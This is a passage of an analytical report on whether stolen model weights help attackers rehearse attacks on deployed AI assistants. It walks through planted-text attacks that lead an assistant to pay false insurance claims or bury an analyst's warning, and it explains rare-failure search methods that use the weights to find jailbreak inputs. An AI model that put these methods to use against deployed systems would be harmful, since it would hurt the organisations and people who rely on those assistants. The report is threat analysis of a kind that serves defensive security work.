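If the model is for sale, an attacker without the weights can use paid access to build an imitation of the assistant and run the tests on that. The provider receives those queries, but may never examine 299 queries that look like ordinary text. For this final check, stolen weights help most when the tests would raise flags or the model isn't for sale.

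Choosing among many drafts takes far more runs, because some drafts do well by luck. Suppose a planner tests 1,000 drafts ten times each, and each draft works half the time. At least one will probably succeed all ten times, since each has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰). That draft will look perfect but fail half the time. After 10,000 runs, the planner still needs to run fresh tests on it to find this out.

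The formula also assumes that the runs differ from one another. The planner therefore has to vary whatever might be different on the night of the operation, such as the other reports in the queue, but may not know what will differ.

### Several steps that all have to work

A planned operation usually has several steps. In the analyst's case, the planted text has to reach the system, pass any filter and change the model's ranking. The ranking then has to go uncorrected by any rule or colleague, and the analyst has to leave the last report unread. If the five steps are independent and each works 90% of the time, the operation works 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. For the operation to work 90% of the time, each step has to work about 97.9% of the time. Demonstrating that takes 143 successes in a row for each step.

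Stolen weights mainly help with the third step, getting the model to follow the planted text. If rehearsal on the copy raised that step's reliability from 90% to almost 100%, the operation's overall chance of success would rise only from 59% to 66%. If the model instead had a 30% chance of following the text, the same rehearsal would raise the overall chance from 20% to 66%. The weights are therefore much more useful to a planner when the main uncertainty is whether the model can be fooled than when it lies in the other steps.

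Real cyber operations have many steps that can fail. Smeets says that attackers can fail to get into a network, get caught soon after entering, make a mistake when deleting data, or lose control of the servers they work from.

### How states have tested cyber operations

The best-known rehearsal was for Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The main press account is *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, New York Times, January 2011), which also appeared in The Hindu as *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011). Unnamed intelligence and military experts told the reporters that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. American and Israeli officials refused to discuss it. Smeets gives a similar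 account, in which the United States and Israel mapped the plant, rebuilt its infrastructure with centrifuges that had belonged to Gaddafi's Libya, and tested their code repeatedly. But his knowledge of the programme also comes from journalists, so his account is not independent confirmation.

Stuxnet appears to have destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. It also recorded normal readings and played them back to the plant's operators while the machines were failing. Some parts of the plant survived, and the worm spread far beyond it, where a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Tests on replica centrifuges could show what the code would do to the machines, but they evidently did not keep the worm inside Natanz.

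Stuxnet took five years to develop, according to forensic evidence that Maschmeyer cites in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity (how severe and widespread the effects are) and control over the target and the effects, so an attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, for example, and reaching more systems makes discovery more likely. He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that investigators have linked to Russia.

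| Operation | Preparation time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | The commission restored its systems from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within 6 hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | The attackers entered wrong addresses, and power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The malware hurt Ukraine's economy but spread out of control |
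| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | The malware stayed under control but had little effect |

Maschmeyer judges that only NotPetya had a measurable strategic effect. A rehearsal might have caught some of the other operations' failures, but not all of them. In 2016, the attackers didn't know that the equipment reversed the order of network addresses in commands. They might have discovered this on an accurate replica. But a replica would not have shown them that the election commission had usable backups or that power company staff could quickly switch to manual control.

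*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) disputes Maschmeyer's wider conclusion, arguing that it ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer defended it in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), writing that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. His five cases are weaker evidence about a state that rehearses carefully, because they come from one conflict and Russia tolerates more risk than many states. People with access to secret information also disagree about how effective cyber operations are. Smeets recalls that Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, thought the cyber options against the Islamic State were often not very effective, while some generals considered them highly effective.

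Smeets also points out that some NATO countries have military cyber units that have never carried out an attack. These units train on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that always differ from real ones in some way. Even a well-tested weapon may not stay usable. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyberweapons can do harm only temporarily, and that how long depends partly on the vulnerability they exploit, the access they need and the damage they are built to do.

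### How far a stolen model resembles the test centrifuges

In some ways a stolen model is a better test object than the centrifuges at Dimona, which were only nearly identical to Iran's. The stolen model is an exact copy, the thief can reset it after every test and run many tests at once, and a successful attack doesn't destroy it.

But the thief has only the equivalent of one machine, while the makers of Stuxnet, by Smeets's account, also rebuilt the plant around it. The copy lacks the victim's prompts, data and users, so the thief has to invent them. The model in service may also change between the rehearsal and the attack. If half of all attacks survive a model replacement, as the previous section assumed, an attack that is 99% reliable on the copy has about a 50% chance of working after one replacement.

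More tests on the copy can't remove this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that the attack works on the copy with a mock version of the analyst's system, thinks there is a 70% chance that the mock version is accurate enough, and expects the attack to work 20% of the time if it isn't. The overall chance of success is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 75%

Another 10,000 perfect runs on the copy would raise that by less than one percentage point. One success on the real system would raise the probability that the mock version is accurate from 70% to 92%, and three successes would raise it to over 99%. The copy could therefore reduce the number of live tests from hundreds to a few, which may be its main benefit for a planned operation. But even a few live tests can reveal the attack, and the planner may have no way to see how the real system ranked a report.

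### When an attacker can afford to fail

Many intelligence operations don't need a particular result at a particular time. Smeets mentions reports that Russia hacked security cameras near the Ukrainian border, probably to help direct drones and other weapons, and a case in which Russian hackers got into an app used by Ukrainian artillery units. A spy who fails to get into one camera can try another. If an agency wants to read a company's documents through its AI assistant, it may not matter whether it succeeds this week or next month.

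For this kind of attacker, the important question is how often a failed attempt alerts the victim. Call the chance of success per attempt p and the chance that a failure gives the attacker away a. If both stay the same and the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

| Success per attempt | a = 0.1% | a = 1% | a = 10% | a = 100% |
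|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 95% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 71% | 20% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the first column, an attacker without the weights has only a 0.2% chance per attempt but still succeeds two times out of three, making about 330 attempts on average. This approach is reasonable for collecting documents, but it would almost certainly fail to hide a warning on a particular night, when the planner gets only one attempt, as in the last column.

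Alerts also matter only if someone acts on them. Maschmeyer writes that discovery usually ends an operation of this kind, but all the companies hit in the 2015 power grid attack had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing.

That attack began with an unreliable method. The hackers used a compromised server at a Portuguese university to email energy company employees about Ukraine's railways. The subject was an odd choice, but somebody opened the attachment. The attack could proceed even if most recipients ignored the message. The attackers needed precision only later, when they had to operate the grid's control systems.

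An ordinary break-in may therefore work better for a state than an attack on the model. Someone who controls the analyst's computer system can delete the warning without having to manipulate the model. Attacking the model makes more sense if the system is hard to break into but processes outside material, such as public news reports.

### Has any state done this with a model?

There appears to be no public evidence of a state using a stolen copy of a victim's model to rehearse an attack. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet reported a warning from US agencies about distillation, which produces a different model that imitates the target. Rehearsing on that model would be like rehearsing on any other surrogate. The closest documented case, in MITRE's catalogue, was a red-team exercise.

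The lack of evidence is hard to interpret. The reported tests at Dimona lasted about two years, and the press described them only after the worm had escaped and researchers had analyzed it. A rehearsal on a stolen model would leave even less for outsiders to find, since it needs no centrifuges or large test site. But outsiders would also find nothing if states had concluded that easier methods were good enough.

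## Can the weights reveal rare failures that queries would miss?

A private copy might help a thief discover unknown attacks as well as rehearse known ones, because some failures may occur on one input in a million or fewer. The insurer's honest customers would almost never set off such a failure, but someone who knew the right input could trigger it at will.

An average success rate of one in a million can mean that one in a million wordings of a claim letter always works, or that every wording works once in a million attempts. There is a special wording to find only in the first case, and real failures probably fall between the two.

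### What plain sampling costs

An attacker needs about 3 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, by the same rule that gave 299 tests for 99% reliability. That is more than four times as many queries as Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed against Anthropic's classifiers, and on a live service the provider receives all of them. On a stolen copy, the only limit is computing power. The table assumes that each test takes ten seconds on one chip.

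| How often the failure occurs | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time on a live service at one query per second | Computing time on a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 83 GPU hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 8,300 GPU hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 9.5 years | 830,000 GPU hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 8.3 million GPU hours |

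With 100 chips, a thief could search for a one-in-a-million failure in about three and a half days. Even with the weights, plain sampling is too slow to find one-in-a-billion failures, so the thief would need a better method for those.

### Steering the search towards rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a random sample. Importance sampling worked best. It deliberately draws unusual inputs, then corrects for the bias this introduces.

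Suppose a letter triggers a failure only if two particular words appear in two particular places, and each word does so in one random letter in 1,000. Both appear together in one letter in a million. A tester who makes each word appear in one letter in ten will see the failure in about one letter in 100, so 300 letters are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. Each word is now 100 times as common as before, so each failure counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, and the estimate comes out at one in a million again. In general, if p(x) is the normal probability of input x, q(x) is its probability under the altered sampling, and F(x) is 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise, then

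probability of failure = average of F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x), over inputs drawn using q

It is hard to know which words to favour, and the weights help because they let an attacker compute gradients. Wu and Hilton used gradients in two methods. One raises the probability of each token according to the gradient's estimate of how much it would help, treating every position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and uses gradients to propose each edit, an idea they adapted from GCG.

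The researchers tested these methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of a given type, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next, which had a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Both importance sampling methods beat plain sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

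The researchers also tried estimating the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. They recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated how often those values would reach the region where the model fails. This worked less well than importance sampling, and it would be of little use to a thief, who needs the input itself.

Importance sampling produces such inputs when it works, but it doesn't always work. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that in small models, a search over inputs often finds none that work for the rarest targets, and so estimates their probability as zero. They proposed searching over the model's internal values instead. That avoids many of the zero estimates, but it produces internal values rather than text an attacker could send.

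Some failures may be impossible to find even with the weights. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. Anyone can still calculate how often that output should occur.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A searcher may also want to know whether a long search is worth starting. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to predict from a few hundred inputs how the best of many thousands would do. They gave each input an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one input in n reaches, which is roughly that of the best input among n. For large n, they found that

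−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the ten most successful inputs in the small sample. The formula has the same form as the Best-of-N curve, but it describes the single best input, while the Best-of-N curve describes the share of requests broken.

For example, suppose the best of 100 letters has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a claim paid and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln Q falls to two thirds of its value, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in the number of letters multiplies it by two thirds again, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the best of 10,000 letters, 1.7% for the best of 100,000 and 6.5% for the best of a million. A thief could learn from 1,000 tests on a stolen copy that a million might yield a usable letter, but would still have to run the million tests to find it.

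Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training. Another model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how well the best question among 10,000 to 90,000 would do. When they used 900 questions to forecast the best of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

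Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could calculate from token probabilities without sampling replies. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies and checked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The formula fitted most but not all substances. The researchers correctly forecast whether any question would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

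The method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the sample. This is a serious weakness for a developer, because attackers may change their approach after release, but it is less of a problem for a thief, who chooses where the inputs come from. The thief could also use forecasts to decide which attacker model to run. In the researchers' test, choosing by forecast identified the better of two question-writing models 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the true difference was more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

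Jones and colleagues warn that directly optimising an input can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Developers estimating how often a model will fail in normal use can ignore these failures, but an attacker can send the input on purpose and may find such failures the most valuable.

### Larger models in 2026

Work published in 2026 has moved to somewhat larger models, but it mostly measures how often a model fails by chance on a fixed input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five open models with safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 replies to each request, sampled with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The most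 resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The researchers changed the model's internal values to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this altered version, and corrected the result as in importance sampling. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires the weights, although the researchers suggest a future version might need only token probabilities and control over the start of the reply.

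Their most useful finding for an attacker was that rewording a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. They had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of almost every request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the best paraphrase. An attacker who sampled only the original wording would have missed this failure. An outsider could still have found it without the weights, because sending each of the 25 paraphrases ten times takes 250 queries and would give about an 88% chance of at least one harmful answer to the best one.

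*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains over plain sampling. Its method retrains the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, while limiting drift from the original, and then corrects the estimate for the retraining. The paper covers more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with retraining included. On the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate usually gave a result within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

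An 800-fold efficiency gain would cut the search for a one-in-a-billion failure in the table above from 8.3 million GPU hours to about 10,000. But the gain was measured on simple events, such as whether a particular token appears, and on models far smaller than any worth stealing. Yang and colleagues kept the models small because checking the estimates took so much sampling.

Their method also needs a signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest using the probability of the delete command, since the agent can't delete the data without issuing it. The quality of the signal matters. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copied promising half-finished replies and dropped unpromising ones. On a small story-writing model,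 this was about twice as efficient as plain sampling when the signal came from the model's internal values, but less than half as efficient when the signal was only how toxic the text already was. They also tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but on much more common events, such as one with a probability of 1 in 400.

### From a rare failure to a usable one

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish estimating how likely a rare event is from exploring what it looks like. The thief needs to know what the failure looks like and which input causes it. Methods that work on a fixed input, such as Yang and colleagues' retraining, may reveal a sequence of steps by which the model could fail. The thief can't make the insurer's assistant follow that sequence, because retraining the stolen copy doesn't change the assistant's weights.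 But a gradient-based search for inputs could use the sequence as its target, instead of an opening that the thief guesses. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could guide a search for jailbreaks. None of these studies tested using rare-event methods to guide such a search.

The thief also has to be able to use the failure. An insult that appears once in a million replies is a rare failure, but it won't get a false claim paid or move a warning to the bottom of an analyst's list. The thief has to decide in advance what to look for, and the failure has to occur in the real service too, despite its differences from the copy.

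### The developer can search first

The developer has the same weights and usually far more computing power. At ten seconds per test, OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours are enough for about 252 million tests. Suppose a thief has 10,000 GPU hours, enough for 3.6 million tests, and OpenAI fixes every failure it finds. If a failure occurs on average once in 252 million tests, OpenAI has a 37% chance of missing it and the thief has a 1.4% chance of finding it, so the chance of both is about 0.5%. That chance is lower for more common failures, which OpenAI would probably have found, and for rarer ones, which the thief probably wouldn't find. Even if the thief had as much computing power as OpenAI, the chance that OpenAI missed a particular failure and the thief found it would be at most 25%.

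But the thief needs only one failure. If the model had 1,000 independent failures of that rarity, the thief could expect to find about five that OpenAI had missed. Nobody knows how many such failures a large model has.

The developer can also test with real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It used these replies to forecast, for example, that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviour. After release, ordinary use can also expose rare failures. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would appear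 about 2,500 times a day. A failure that stays hidden is therefore more likely to require an input that ordinary users would never write.

Developers can also use information that would not help a thief. An estimate that a failure exists, without any example of it, could be enough for a developer to delay a release. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could even train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. When a method does find examples, the developer can train against them, but Wu and Hilton note that such adversarial training generally gives weak protection against failures that a different search method would find. A thief who uses a new method might therefore find failures in a model that its developer has searched at length.

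The calculation also assumes that the developer and the thief are looking for the same failures. OpenAI's 700,000 hours went into searching for universal jailbreaks, whereas a false claim would exploit a combination of model, prompt and tools that only the insurer uses. The insurer could test that combination itself, but it rents the model, so it would have to search for failures through the provider's service, without the weights.

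## Which attackers would find theft worth its cost?

A thief who wants to study the model's weights must first get them out of the developer's systems. Anyone who can do that may also have easier ways to get a false claim paid.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. The table gives the rough upper limit for each class, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

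| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
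| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most important operations of the most capable states |

Disgruntled employees have far less money and expertise than the rest of class 3, but they already have access to the organisation.

RAND defines five security levels to match its five classes of attacker. A developer at level 3 can probably stop classes 1 to 3, but can't count on stopping a capable state. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the experts it consulted thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

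The budgets leave out what the attacker already has. Class 4 attackers can also intercept communications and use a state's legal cover, which a criminal group could not buy for $10 million. States also reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them much less than its full price.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. A developer that blocks most of them can still lose its weights through one it missed, such as a poorly protected extra copy.

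### How well developers protect their weights

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

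Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security is one of its main priorities and that it has several layers of protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

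Security firms have broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic during authorised tests. Researchers at Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Cathedral spent several days trying to get through Anthropic's well-protected software, then switched to the outside software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in within 12 hours. The agents found meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages about new models, but did not reach the weights, source code or users' conversations. Anthropic says its monitoring noticed some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

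These tests show that a company's office systems can be much easier to enter than the systems that store its weights. They are weaker evidence of how hard the weights would be for a state to reach, since a state could spend a year working towards them from the office systems.

#### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of early December 2026, there still appear to be no confirmed reports of such a theft, or of anyone using stolen weights against the model's owner.

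However, RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its sources describe a Meta model that leaked online in 2023 and a model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presumably does not count these leaks as thefts.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

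### Other ways to get the same result

Fooling the model is only one way an attacker can get the insurer to pay a false claim. The table compares the main options.

| Route | Rough cost | What the attacker gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing the assistant | From cents to hundreds of dollars in queries, plus skilled work | An attack tested on a real service | Flags and bans |
| Stealing an employee's login | Sometimes within a class 1 budget | Whatever that employee can do | The employee or a log reveals it |
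| Bribing or planting an insider | Depends on the person | Approvals, documents and knowledge of the insurer's checks | The insider reports it or confesses |
| Supplying false data | Low if the system reads outside material | A wrong decision from a model that is working normally | Somebody checks the facts |
| Breaking into the insurer | Perhaps a few weeks of a skilled hacker's time | The database, system prompt and tools | Detection during the break-in |
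| Stealing the weights | Probably a class 4 operation, up to $10 million | A private copy of the model | Detection at the developer, then the risks of the attack itself |

The last cost is an estimate. If a developer at level 3 can stop most class 3 operations, a thief who wants a good chance of success needs class 4 resources. A criminal group with $1 million might be able to steal the weights of a developer below level 3.

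The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. They were judging attempts to steal know-how from AI developers, but an insurer's staff can make the same mistakes. With a claims clerk's login, the attacker could approve the payment without dealing with the model. Some tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

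The same experts were most concerned about human sources, such as employees who take bribes or talk too freely. A clerk at the insurer could explain which payments get a second check, something an attacker couldn't reliably learn from the model's weights or its replies. But anyone the attacker approaches could become a witness.

An attacker can succeed with false data without exploiting any weakness in the model. If a claim letter includes a convincing forged repair bill, the assistant may pay because it is working as intended. The forgery should also keep working after the insurer changes models, whereas an attack fitted to one set of weights might not. An enemy who wants the intelligence analyst to ignore a warning could plant several reports that contradict it.

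Ordinary break-ins may be getting easier. OpenAI's models took hours to carry out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for a similar one, according to unnamed people quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI had been running those models without their usual safeguards, so most attackers could not rent the same help. AI hacking tools could also make stealing weights less work, but the insurer probably has weaker security than the developer, which would make it the easier target.

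### Who could gain enough

An attacker who steals weights only to improve one attack should compare the cost with the extra chance of success. Let C be the cost of the theft, q the chance that it succeeds, V the value of a successful attack, and p₀ and p₁ the attack's chances without and with the weights. The theft is worth its cost only if

q × (p₁ − p₀) × V > C

In the earlier analyst example, rehearsal raised the chance of success from 20% to 66% if the model was hard to fool, and from 59% to 66% if it was easy. If the theft costs $10 million and succeeds half the time, a successful operation must be worth more than about $43 million to justify the theft when the model is hard to fool, and more than about $286 million when it is easy.

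An individual can't afford to steal a leading model and usually lacks the chips to run one, so would do better to probe the service or steal a password. An employee of the developer who already has access to the weights is an exception, but would still need somewhere to run them and a reason to attack a customer.

A criminal group could perhaps steal the weights from a developer whose security is below level 3, but fraud rarely justifies the expense. Suppose the theft costs $1 million, succeeds half the time and raises a fraudulent insurance claim's chance of payment by 46 percentage points. If each claim is worth $20,000, the group would need to submit about 217 claims to break even, and the insurer might notice the pattern long before then. The 46-point gain also overstates the benefit to criminals, who can try again when a claim fails. They could make more by selling the weights or demanding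 money from the developer.

A company may want the abilities of a rival's model, and the distillation campaigns against Anthropic showed that companies can copy some of these through customer accounts. It might also want to read a competitor's documents through the competitor's AI assistant, but it could get them through a cheaper form of espionage, without also committing a serious crime against the model's developer.

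#### Capable states

A capable state can afford the theft. The $10 million limit for class 4 is about 0.3% of the $3.7 billion or more that the US Defense Department budgeted for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. The leading states can run more than 100 operations of this size a year.

But a state could also spend the money on breaking into the analyst's network. With the figures above, an attacker who tries to steal the weights first, and goes ahead without them if the theft fails, has a 0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 20% = 43% chance of success. A break-in for the same money would be the better choice if it had more than a 43% chance of working. (This assumes that a failed theft does not put the analyst's side on guard.)

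Theft therefore makes most sense when the developer is easier to break into than the victim. That could happen if a government runs a commercial model on a secret network. RAND's measures for level 5 include protection equivalent to that required for some of the most sensitive US secrets, so the network could be much harder to enter than a company at level 3. An attacking state could steal the weights from the company and plant text in material that the network imports, such as news reports. Without the weights, it could not test drafts of that text on the same model. But secret networks are not always the harder target, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

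Some states may not need to break in to get the weights. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Such a government could order a developer to hand over a copy, or send officers to the data centre to take one, and then use it to rehearse attacks on foreign companies that use the model. If the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi 2.6, anyone can rehearse attacks this way.

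### When the weights are stolen for another reason

Most published warnings about theft concern what the thief could do with the copy. RAND argues that training a leading model is expensive, while running a stolen one is cheap. It compares reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with the less than half a cent a thief would spend to generate a thousand tokens. Sella Nevo, the lead author, was more concerned about future models. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years.

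*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a rival state could use stolen weights to erase years of technological advantage, or a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute it widely. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* comes closer to describing the use of stolen weights against their owner. It lists "targeted attacks" among the possible results of theft or tampering, but does not explain how theft would help an attacker carry them out.

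The best evidence that theft adds little comes from research on other questions. People often succeed in attacking AI systems without the weights, as AISI's testers and the participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition did. An attacker might reasonably conclude that a good team of testers would be more useful than stolen weights. But these results come from many people making many attempts, often with permission, and a team that has to stay hidden may do worse.

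The two views are compatible. A state might steal a model for its abilities and later find that the copy also helps it prepare attacks, so the attacks alone would not have to justify the theft. The reasons to steal models for their abilities are also growing. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one.

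For an attacker who already has the weights, the remaining cost could be small. At RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a model, and assuming 10,000 tokens per test, the 299 tests needed to show 99% reliability would cost about $15. The 3 million tests needed to look for a one-in-a-million failure would cost about $150,000. Even then, an attack that raised the chance of success by 46 percentage points would be worthwhile if success was worth more than about $326,000, compared with $43 million when the attacker had to pay for the theft. The attacker would also need staff and a good imitation of the victim's system, and newer models may cost more to run.

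The weights could reach people who could never have stolen them. If a thief published the model, a criminal group could run gradient searches on it, paying only for computing, as it already can with open models. But the developer would know about the leak and could respond.

A state that keeps its copy secret has a different reason to hold back. An attack that works the first time, with no sign of earlier testing, might lead the developer to suspect a theft, though the attacker could also have used a similar open model or been lucky. If investigators found how the thief got in, the developer could close that route before training its next model. For a state that also wants the next model, one false ranking on the analyst's list may not be worth that risk.
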